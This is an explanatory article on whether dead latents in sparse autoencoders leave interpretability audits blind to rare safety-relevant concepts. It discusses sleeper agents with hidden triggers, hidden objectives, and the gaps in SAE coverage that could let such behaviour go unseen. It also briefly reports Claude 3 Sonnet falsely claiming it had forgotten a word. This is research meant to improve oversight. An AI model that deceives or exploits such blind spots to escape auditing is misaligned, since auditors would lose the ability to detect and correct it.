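# Do dead latents in sparse autoencoders hide rare safety-relevant concepts?

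## What dead latents are, and what makes a safety-relevant concept rare

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can have millions of entries. Each entry, called a latent, is a direction together with a rule for when it fires. Many latents stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script, so people who audit language models read them to learn what a model represents. In some SAEs, however, a large part of the dictionary is dead by the end of training, meaning that those latents never fire. (Vector quantization, a compression method, has a similar problem called codebook collapse, in which most of the learned codes fall out of use.) Auditors worry that the missing latents are the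 ones they most want to see, such as one for a hidden objective or for a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

### Why neurons are the wrong unit

A layer of a neural network outputs a vector of numbers, its activation, with one number per neuron. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When they looked for a neuron that tracked Arabic script, the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture.

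The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so if a model has more concepts than that, some directions must overlap. A reading along one direction then picks up traces of any overlapping concept present on the same input (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Superposition works only because most concepts are absent most of the time. Suppose two concepts share a single dimension, one pushing its value up and the other down. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present. If each appears independently on one token (a word or piece of a word) in a thousand, both appear together on one token in a million. Shi and colleagues report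 that this kind of thresholded reading recovers both concepts almost perfectly as they become sparser, while every purely linear reading leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to mixed inputs even when a layer has enough neurons for all its concepts. Whether or not superposition is the cause, single neurons are a poor guide to a model's concepts, so researchers look for directions in activation space instead.

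### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *x* be an activation with *d* numbers, and let the SAE have *m* latents, with *m* usually much larger than *d*. The SAE computes

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder gives every latent a score, $a_i$. A sparsity rule, σ, sets most of the scores to zero and leaves the sparse code *z*. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that remain, each multiplied by its value in *z*; the direction of latent *i* is the *i*th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Whatever the sum misses, $x - \hat{x}$, is the residual. Training minimises a loss that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write in a form general enough for all the common designs:

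$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, *S* penalises codes that are not sparse, and the last term is an optional extra that some designs use against dead latents. The designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule:

- **ReLU:** $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$, with the sum of the values in *z* as the penalty *S*.
- **TopK:** keep the *k* largest scores on each token and zero the rest, with no penalty.
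- **BatchTopK:** keep the *n* × *k* largest scores across a batch of *n* tokens, so that some tokens use more latents than others.
- **JumpReLU:** $z_i = a_i$ if $a_i$ exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

The ReLU penalty has the side effect of shrinking the values of latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses TopK partly to avoid this, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduces JumpReLU to address the same problem.

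In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be in the residual, which no latent describes.

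To interpret a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a person or a language model what those texts share. If an auditor already knows which concept to look for, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept, is simpler and often detects it at least as well as an SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are useful when the user cannot name the concept beforehand, because an SAE produces its list of concepts without anyone specifying what should be on it. An objective that nobody suspects is one such case, and it is also where a gap in the list would do the most damage.

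### Why a dead latent stays dead, and how long one must wait to call it dead

Training adjusts each latent by following the gradient of the loss, but on tokens where a latent doesn't fire, the gradients for its direction and its encoder weights are both zero. The gradient for the direction of latent *i* is the residual multiplied by $-2z_i$, which is zero when $z_i$ is zero. The gradient for its encoder weights passes through the sparsity rule, which blocks it wherever the rule has zeroed the latent's score. A latent that fires on no token therefore gets no gradient from any token, however badly the SAE reconstructs the concept it could have represented.

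Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two ways a latent can be dead. Its score may be negative on every input, or, in a TopK SAE, its score may be positive on some inputs but never among the *k* largest. Either condition can be temporary. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is shared across the SAE and keeps changing, which can raise a dead latent's score above zero, and the scores of competing latents can fall until the dead latent's score is among the *k* largest. Revival methods intervene directly, for example by resetting a dead latent's weights or adding a loss that dead latents can help to lower.

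A latent that "never fires" is one that did not fire in the data someone checked, and the amount of data varies considerably between papers. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, over which about 2% of the latents in their smallest SAE were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues adopted the same window and found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, but 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE trained with them. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives 10 million tokens as typical but uses a window of 1,000 training steps, which would be about 4 million tokens at the batch size Bussmann and colleagues used. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic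 Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 steps for one language model and 1,000 for another, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million node embeddings, the weather model's rough equivalent of tokens.

These differences hardly matter for common concepts, but they can determine whether a latent for a rare concept is counted as dead. Suppose a latent fires, on average, once in 10 million tokens. If its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token window and being counted as dead, compared with less than one chance in ten thousand over the window that Bricken and colleagues used. In real text, topics cluster within documents, which makes long stretches without firing even more likely.

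A cut-off on the firing rate can cause a further error by counting interpretable latents as dead. Barez and colleagues suggest that a latent may be counted as dead if it fires on under 0.01% of inputs, though they add that the threshold should adapt to the case. In one of the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, the interpretable latents clustered around a firing rate of 0.001%, so this cut-off would have declared many of them dead. The same dictionary had a second cluster of latents that fired about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of these were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues took the cluster to be an artefact of training. A long enough window would count these latents as alive, even though an auditor could learn almost nothing from them. A percentage of dead latents therefore means little without its window, and even with the window it doesn't measure how many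 concepts are missing.

### Concept frequency and coverage

Concept frequency, one of the quantities that link dead latents to missing concepts, is the share of tokens in the SAE's training data on which a concept is present. It differs from the rate at which a latent fires. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, but their main latent for it also fired on other text (81% of the tokens on which it was active were Arabic) and missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fired.

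Coverage is the share of concepts in a given set that have their own latent. To measure it, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named a concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model then explained each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had latents for about 60% of them.

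Chemical elements that were mentioned often in the training text nearly always had a latent, while those seldom mentioned did not. It is less clear whether a concept must be frequent in the SAE's training data or in the model's, because Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture much like the one used to train Sonnet. The distinction matters little for a borough, which is about equally frequent in both. But a behaviour that a model acquired in later training, and that web text does not contain, can be frequent in the model's data and absent from the SAE's.

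### Three ways for a safety-relevant concept to be rare

In this literature, a concept is loosely called safety-relevant if it plausibly bears on some way a model could cause harm. Such a concept can be rare because few people write about it. For example, an obscure toxin is mentioned very rarely in any general corpus, and a model may know its synthesis from a handful of documents. The figures for boroughs and elements measure this kind of rarity.

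Deception, by contrast, is a common topic in writing, and Templeton and colleagues easily found latents for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. The texts that most strongly activated these latents were largely film dialogue and web comments in which people deceive one another or talk about deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and lying are separate. Deception by the model itself is rare, so a high concept frequency for "deception" may be almost useless for estimating how often the SAE was trained on activations from a model that was deceiving someone.

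Some behaviours appear only under an unusual trigger. A sleeper agent is a model trained to act normally until its input contains a cue, such as a particular date or phrase, and then to do something else. The triggered behaviour may occur every time the cue is present, but it never occurs on text without the cue.

Different audits look for different rare concepts. Someone checking whether a model could help a poisoner cares about obscure toxins, but can name them, write prompts about them and train probes. An auditor looking for a hidden objective cares about behaviour that the model seldom shows or that appears only in response to a trigger. Triggered behaviour is harder to test for, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write test prompts for it.

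These are also the cases that SAE training data is least likely to contain. The data usually consists of activations recorded while the model reads text written by other people. Templeton and colleagues included nothing in the "Human" and "Assistant" format in which people use Claude. Bussmann and colleagues used web text cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens, and Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens. Sequences this short leave little room for a model to be given a task, form a plan and mislead someone about it. Training for longer on the same sort of data would add text about more toxins and boroughs, but no examples of the model deceiving its user.

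Some latent may still respond. Templeton and colleagues found that latents learned from text alone also fired on images, and that their latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that had them. They tentatively hoped that training an autoencoder on abstract discussion of a danger might be enough for its latents to catch concrete instances. One of their examples suggests that the match may be indirect. When they told Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed that it had, which it cannot do. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and turning it up made the model reveal the word. This is a single prompt and a mild untruth, but an auditor who had searched only for a latent labelled "deception" might have missed the conflict latent.

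Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the data. A latent that responded only to a triggered behaviour would be silent on any amount of ordinary text, so it would be dead by every count described above. But a latent that was silent throughout training would have received no gradient from which to learn that behaviour, so there is little reason to expect dead latents to be detectors for rare concepts. If dead latents do hinder an audit, the more likely reason is that they failed to learn concepts they might have learned.

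There are three competing answers to whether dead latents hide rare safety-relevant concepts. One is that dead latents are why the dictionary lacks latents for rare concepts, because each dead latent could have represented one. Another is that the training objective leaves rare concepts without latents whether or not any latents die, because a latent for a rare concept reduces the average reconstruction error too little for training to produce it. The third is that a concept without its own latent is not hidden, because an auditor who knows how to look can still find the information in a combination of other latents or in the residual.

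## The view that dead latents cost a dictionary its rare concepts

On this view, each dead latent could have learned a rare concept that the dictionary now lacks. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but about 22 million of them were dead, which left an auditor about 12 million to use. Support for the view comes partly from years of research on unused codes in vector quantization, and partly from Templeton and colleagues' finding that dictionaries with more alive latents covered rarer concepts.

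### How codes fall out of use

A vector quantizer replaces each input vector with the nearest entry in a list of *K* codes, the codebook. In an image model, a neural network called the encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, the quantizer swaps that vector for its nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the codes. During training, each input *x* pulls its nearest code a small step η towards itself and leaves every other code alone:

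$$c_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} c_k + \eta\,(x - c_k) & \text{if } c_k \text{ is the code nearest to } x,\\ c_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a fixed encoder, this rule is a noisy version of k-means, the standard clustering method. K-means alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. A centre with no points assigned to it has no mean to move to, so it stays where it is. An unchosen code stays where it is for the same reason.

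In practice the encoder trains at the same time as the codebook, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that every code starts as the mean of the inputs nearest to it. The first batch of images changes the encoder's weights, which shifts the vectors of all images, not just those in the batch. The codes selected for that batch move too, but the rest stay where they are. When another image comes up, its vector may now be closer to a different code. Its old code then isn't selected, and it falls further behind as the encoder keeps changing. Lu and colleagues call this drift the fundamental cause of codebook collapse. *Soft Convex Quantization* (Gautam and colleagues, 2023) had earlier described a similar effect as the rich getting richer, because the codes closest to the encoder's output get the strongest training signal.

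If drift kills codes, it should most affect those that serve rare groups. With batches of 4,096 vectors, a code whose group supplies one vector in a thousand gets about four updates per batch. A code whose group supplies one in a million gets one update every 244 batches on average, while the encoder moves 244 times. This is an inference from Lu and colleagues' account, because they did not compare rare groups with common ones. They predicted that larger batches would help because more codes would get an update before the encoder moved. In a test with 64 codes, the rebuilt images got steadily closer to the originals as the batch size grew. That fits their account, although image quality is only an indirect sign of how many codes were in use.

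But drift cannot be the whole explanation. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou et al., 2026) compared quantizers on the output of a frozen encoder, whose vectors could not drift. Plain vector quantization still used only 0.2% of its 65,536 codes. A bad starting position is enough to cause this. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo et al., 2026) drew inputs from one Gaussian and starting codes from another with the same spread. Existing methods did well when the two had the same centre, and poorly when the inputs' centre was five standard deviations away in every coordinate. In a simpler test, with inputs and codes scattered over two discs of equal size, moving the discs together raised the share of codes in use from 2% to 100%. A bad starting position carries over to SAEs more easily than drift does. The language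 model is frozen while the SAE trains on it, so its activations don't drift, but a latent's initial weights can still be badly matched to them.

Codebook codes with more dimensions are harder to keep in use. This also makes the comparison look worse for large SAEs, because activations in large language models have thousands of dimensions. One method that Lu and colleagues tested on celebrity portraits used 34% of their largest codebook when each code had 3 dimensions, and practically none of it when each had 64. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, likewise got more accurate images and broader codebook use from 16 dimensions than from 64. They also gained by starting the codes from real encoder outputs and by resetting idle codes.

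Adding codes to a quantizer may not increase the number it uses or reduce its reconstruction error. When Fang, Guo and colleagues trained plain quantizers on photographs of faces, the quantizer with 16,384 codes used 3.8% of them, the one with 50,000 used 1.2%, and the one with 100,000 used 0.6%. Each used roughly 600 codes and had a reconstruction error of about 0.012. With a method that kept every code in use, the error was 0.0093 for the smallest codebook and 0.0083 for the largest.

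The idle codes were therefore a real loss. Fang, Mou and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible error for its size uses every code, because an idle code could always lower the error by taking over part of another code's group. If latents behave like codes, a dictionary that is 65% dead could describe the model's activations much better than it does.

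### Why a fully used codebook can still miss a rare group

Fang, Mou and colleagues also prove that the theorem doesn't hold in reverse, because a codebook can use every code and still be far from the lowest error. In an experiment by Fang, Guo and colleagues, all methods quantized the same vectors with 4,096 codes. The plain method used 38.2% of its codes and had an error of 0.305. A variant that sets each code to a running average of its inputs used 99.9% and had a slightly higher error, 0.321. Fang, Mou and colleagues compared thirteen quantizers and found that the ranking by quantization error almost perfectly matched the ranking by image quality (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the share of codes in use was only loosely related to quality (−0.54).

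The share in use is a poor guide because it counts a code that serves one input the same as a code that serves a million. An earlier version of the face study, *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025), therefore pairs it with perplexity. If code *k* serves a share $p_k$ of the inputs, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

which equals *K* when all codes serve equal shares and falls towards 1 as a single code takes over. It can be read as an effective number of codes. The running-average variant, with 99.9% of its 4,096 codes in use, had a perplexity of only 1,807.

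Using all codes equally often is no better as a goal for someone who cares about rare groups. If 4,096 codes were used equally often, each would be used for 0.024% of inputs, and a group that made up 0.001% would have to share its code with other inputs. A code reserved for that group would be used less often than the others, making usage less even. Low perplexity can mean that most inputs use a few codes or that some codes are used for rare groups, and perplexity alone isn't enough to tell which.

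A small example shows how a rare group can go without a code even when training works perfectly. Spread 99.9% of the points evenly over an interval of width 1, and put the other 0.1% together at a single spot some distance away. There are two centres to place. One option is to give each group its own centre. The rare points then have no error, and the common points have a mean squared error of 1/12, the variance of an even spread over a width of 1. The other option is to give both centres to the common group, one for each half of the interval. This cuts the common points' error to 1/48, but the rare points must now use the nearer of the two centres, at a distance *D*. The total errors are

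$$E_{\text{separate}} = \frac{0.999}{12} \approx 0.0833, \qquad E_{\text{split}} = \frac{0.999}{48} + 0.001\,D^2 \approx 0.0208 + 0.001\,D^2.$$

Giving the rare group its own centre is better only if *D* exceeds about 7.9, nearly eight times the width of the common group. At any shorter distance, the best arrangement puts neither centre on the rare group, though both are still used.

For a rare group with a share *q* of the points, the break-even distance is about $1/(4\sqrt{q})$. A group a hundred times rarer must be ten times as far away to get the second centre, and for a share of one in a million the distance is 250 widths. Extra centres change the outcome, because each further split of the common group gains less than the one before. If *D* is 3, the third centre still goes to the common group, but the fourth goes to the rare one. So a codebook with four centres could miss the rare group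 because one of them is dead, but a codebook with three would miss it even with none dead.

With many groups and many codes, the best division follows from how fast the error falls as a group gets more codes. Fang, Mou and colleagues prove that, for the least favourable distribution of inputs in a *d*-dimensional cube, the lowest possible error with *K* codes shrinks in proportion to $K^{-2/d}$. Now take well-separated groups of the same shape and size, where group *i* has a share $p_i$ of the inputs and gets $n_i$ codes. Assuming the same rate within each group, the best division minimises

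$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-2/d} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = K.$$

At the minimum, one more code must be worth the same wherever it goes, which makes $p_i\, n_i^{-(d+2)/d}$ equal across groups. Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,d/(d+2)}.$$

This is the standard result for optimal quantizers. The exponent, *d*/(*d* + 2), is below 1, so a rare group gets more codes per input than a common one. Fang, Guo and colleagues print the exponent upside down, as (*d* + 2)/*d*, which would give rare groups less than their proportional share. The table divides 10,000 codes between one common group and one rare one.

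| Dimensions *d* | Exponent | Codes for a group with 1% of inputs | Codes for a group with 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1,777 | 909 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 247 | 40 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 115 | 12 |
| Very many | 1 | 100 | 10 |

In one dimension, doubling a group's codes cuts its error to a quarter. The common group soon has little left to gain, so the rare group gets almost a tenth of the codebook despite making up only a thousandth of the inputs. In 64 dimensions, doubling a group's codes removes only about 2% of its error. The common group keeps benefiting from more codes, so the rare group's share of the codebook is only slightly larger than its share of the inputs. Fang, Mou and colleagues also show that the error falls faster when the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so the relevant dimension is that of the region the data fills. A language model's activations probably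 fill fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, but more than one or two.

The formula describes groups that already have many codes each. Whether a group gets its first code depends on how far it is from the codes of other groups, as on the interval. In both calculations, the rare group ends up with few codes or none because that is the best use of a limited codebook. Codebook collapse therefore supports the view less than it first seems to. It shows that training can waste capacity and that recovering the capacity lowers the error. But the theorem about idle codes establishes only that an idle code could usefully split some group, and the most useful group to split is often a common one. If a codebook has many dead codes and no code for a rare group, the dead codes may be the reason, or the group might have had no code even if every code were live. Dead codes deprive a group of a code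 only when the group is just below the point at which a code becomes worthwhile, like the group that would have received the fourth centre.

### Where latents differ from codes

There is some evidence that dead latents also waste capacity in SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs reconstructed activations substantially worse when they did nothing to reduce the number of dead latents. But reconstruction error, like the error of a codebook, is an average over tokens, and common concepts dominate it.

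The comparison with codebooks is also limited because a quantizer describes each input with a single code, which must stand for the whole vector, while an SAE adds up the directions of several latents (on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 per token on average). When a rare concept has no latent of its own, other latents can therefore still describe part of it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could pick out with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. In the interval example, the rare group's error was its full squared distance from the nearest centre. In an SAE, the error comes only from the part of the activation that the other latents miss, so giving the concept its own latent may reduce the training loss by less.

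Codebooks and SAEs also differ in how widely they spread the training signal. In a standard codebook, each input trains one code. Gautam and colleagues instead described each input as a weighted average of several codes, used a procedure that sends a training signal to the whole codebook, and reported up to a tenfold improvement in codebook use. SAEs fall between the two, because a token trains every latent that fires on it but none of the millions that don't. A latent should therefore stay in use more easily than a code, since it doesn't have to be the single best match for any input, but latents in the largest dictionary on Sonnet evidently still died.

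Finally, several latents can divide up a single concept. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each of the eleven covering something more specific. Similarly, the second centre on the interval split the common group. The larger dictionaries also contained concepts that the smallest lacked, such as a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart among the smallest dictionary's nearby latents. Some of the additional latents in a bigger dictionary therefore represent new concepts, while others represent finer distinctions within old ones. There is no reason to expect that the dead latents in the largest dictionary would all represent new concepts if they became active.

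### The coverage study on Claude 3 Sonnet

Because of these differences, the view needs evidence from SAEs themselves. The best evidence is Templeton and colleagues' coverage study of May 2024. The model they studied is several generations old, but their result still gives a rough idea of how rare a concept can be before a dictionary of a given size is likely to miss it.

The study first looked at the London boroughs and found latents for about 60% of them in the largest dictionary, although Sonnet could name tens of streets in many of them. To find out which concepts get latents, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They favoured concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, and chose names that ranged from very common to very rare. To estimate how often each concept appeared,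 they searched a stand-in for the SAE's training data for its name with a space on either side. This method has faults, such as counting every use of the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

The researchers used the same test as for the boroughs, counting a latent if its explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as most important. For Richard Feynman, a latent explained as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have counted, but one explained as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely have counted. The test is lenient for an auditor's purposes, because the researchers already had the concept's name and only needed to find a matching latent.

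In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. For a given dictionary, the frequency at which a concept became likely to have a latent was roughly the same across categories. The chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of alive latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlapped in a single S-shape on a logarithmic scale. The table applies this rule to each dictionary, first as it was and then as if every latent were alive.

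| Latents | Dead | Alive | Frequency for a 50% chance of a latent | The same with every latent alive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 1.02 times |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 4.2 million | 1.5 times |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 34 million | 2.8 times |

For the largest dictionary, complete revival would lower the threshold by a factor of about 2.8. The main gain would be in concepts that occur between once in 12 million tokens and once in 34 million. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow that law, a threshold 2.8 times lower would include about 2.8 times as many concepts. Someone who wants the longest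 possible list of what a model represents therefore has good reason to care about dead latents.

Someone looking for one particular, very rare concept has much less reason to worry about dead latents. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times the number alive in the largest dictionary and about 30 times its total, so reviving every dead latent would still leave it far too small. If a triggered behaviour never occurs in the SAE's training data, its frequency is zero, and no dictionary is large enough.

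Revived latents would also need enough training data to learn rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a latent for it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of latents. On that assumption, a dictionary with 34 million alive latents would need about 2.8 times as much data as one with 12 million. It is unknown whether the largest SAE was trained on enough data to support 34 million useful latents. If it wasn't, many of its dead latents could not have learned a rare concept from that data, and reviving them without more data would achieve little.

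A more basic objection is that the table treats the number of alive latents as the cause of the threshold. The three training runs do not establish that, because they differed in several ways. The largest dictionary had the most latents in total as well as the most alive. Its training length came from an analysis in which the best length grew with the best dictionary size, so under this recipe a larger dictionary would normally see more tokens, and with them more examples of every rare concept. With three runs, the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of more alive latents. The overlap of the rescaled curves is some evidence for the number alive over the total number, since the two differ by a factor of 2.8 in the largest dictionary and hardly at all in the smallest. But the overlap was approximate, and a factor of 2.8 is less than half a power of ten on a logarithmic scale.

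Cause and effect may also run the other way. Each concept that gets its own latent adds one to the count of alive latents, provided the concept appears in the sample used for counting. A dictionary that learned more rare concepts for any reason would therefore have more alive latents, so coverage and the alive count would be correlated to some degree even if dead latents never prevented a dictionary from learning a concept.

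The sample also distorts the count of dead latents, because it held only 10 million tokens and the 50% threshold for the largest dictionary was around one in 12 million. A latent that fired only on a concept of that frequency would have had a 43% chance of being counted as dead, assuming independent occurrences. Real latents tend to fire on related text as well, which would lower that chance. Even so, some of the 22 million "dead" latents may have been working detectors for rare concepts. In that case, more than 12 million latents were alive, and full revival would lower the threshold by a factor of less than 2.8.

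A better test would train dictionaries of the same size on the same tokens and vary only how many latents die. If the dictionaries with fewer dead latents covered rarer concepts, neither dictionary size nor the amount of data could explain the difference. Methods that revive dead latents make this experiment possible, as long as researchers measure coverage of rare concepts and not just the number of latents revived.

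## The view that the training objective favours common concepts, whether or not latents die

On this view, rare concepts get no latents because they contribute too little to the average loss, so reviving dead latents would mostly add latents for more common concepts. The view is supported by a mathematical model of how best to divide up latents and by experiments on artificial data whose concepts the researchers chose.

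### The best use of a limited number of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapt a model of how neural networks divide up their capacity. Suppose that concept *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and that the SAE devotes $n_i$ latents to it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss the concept causes when it is present, counting both reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The model assumes that each latent fires for one concept only and that different concepts lie at right angles to one another. The losses then add up, and the best dictionary of *N* latents minimises

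$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The simplest concepts are either absent or present at a fixed strength. When present, such a concept adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and a smaller amount, λ, if it has one, because a latent that fires incurs the sparsity penalty. More latents for the same concept don't reduce the loss further. Giving concept *i* a latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the concept's frequency. Since 1 − λ is the same for every concept, the best dictionary of *N* latents has one for each of the *N* most frequent concepts.

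This fits the pattern on Claude 3 Sonnet, where dictionaries with more alive latents covered rarer concepts. It also means that the objective and dead latents can both matter. When some latents are dead, the objective still favours using the rest for the most frequent concepts, so the dictionary leaves out more of the rare ones. A revived latent would add the next most frequent concept, which is unlikely to be the one an auditor wants.

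Real concepts also differ in strength. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length *m* to the activation whenever it is present. Without a latent, it causes a squared error of $m^2$ on each of those tokens, so in a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, a latent for it is worth roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx p\,m^2.$$

A concept of length 1 that appears on one token in 10,000 has a gain of 0.0001. A concept that appears on one token in a million has a gain of 0.000144 if its length is 12, so the objective favours giving it a latent over the common one. At length 8, its gain is only 0.000064, and the objective favours the common concept. A concept a hundred times rarer needs ten times the length to have the same gain, just as the rare group on the interval had to be ten times as far away. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, the gain becomes $p(m^2-\lambda)$, which is negative for any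 concept with $m^2$ below λ, so such a concept shouldn't get a latent however common it is.

*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes a similar effect in BatchTopK SAEs. In its artificial data, some concepts were present on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and others on 20% of samples with a strength of 0.2. According to the paper, the rarer, stronger concepts should dominate the selection of latents in each batch. By the formula above, they are worth 2.5 times as much (0.02 against 0.008). A concept on 2% of samples is hardly rare, but the example shows why frequency alone doesn't determine whether a hidden objective would get a latent. An objective that strongly changes the activations on a few tokens has a better chance than one that changes them slightly.

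### Concepts that can use up many latents

Language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, so the concept "day of the week" takes up two dimensions and has a position as well as a strength. A concept whose values lie along a curve or surface is called a feature manifold.

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. When they used 8 or 24 latents instead of 4, each latent covered a shorter arc and fired less often, and the total loss was slightly lower. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle. All of these latents would be alive and would help lower the loss, but an auditor who had already found the circle would learn little from the extra ones.

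To see when this crowds out rarer concepts, suppose that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets *n* latents, and that the *i*th most frequent concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small β means that extra latents keep bringing small improvements for a long time. A large α means that frequency drops steeply down the list. The best division follows from the same argument as for a codebook, with β in place of 2/*d*:

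$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts with a latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent concept was a manifold, all the others were on-or-off concepts, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. The figure is easy to check with β = 0.05. If the manifold has *n* latents, the last one is worth as much as a latent for concept *i* when

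$$\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)} = i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

Setting *n* to 97 million gives an *i* of about 2.9 million. So 97% of the latents all describe the same concept, and none of them is dead. The rarest concept with a latent is about 190 times as common as it would be if every latent had a different concept. By comparison, the dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary raised its threshold by a factor of at most 2.8.

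Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, and some of their own experiments suggest they may not. SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions did improve slowly, with β at about 0.05. But real concepts usually vary in strength as well as position, and when the artificial data did too, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues say this is probably the strongest argument against manifolds absorbing large numbers of latents.

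Michaud and colleagues' estimates of α are more speculative. One puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size, which might reflect how often the models need each concept. Another uses two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Michaud and colleagues ranked each SAE's latents by firing frequency, which fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, which appears to be a mistake. By their definition, the slope is −(1 + α), so α would be about −0.43 or −0.26, smaller than any possible β.

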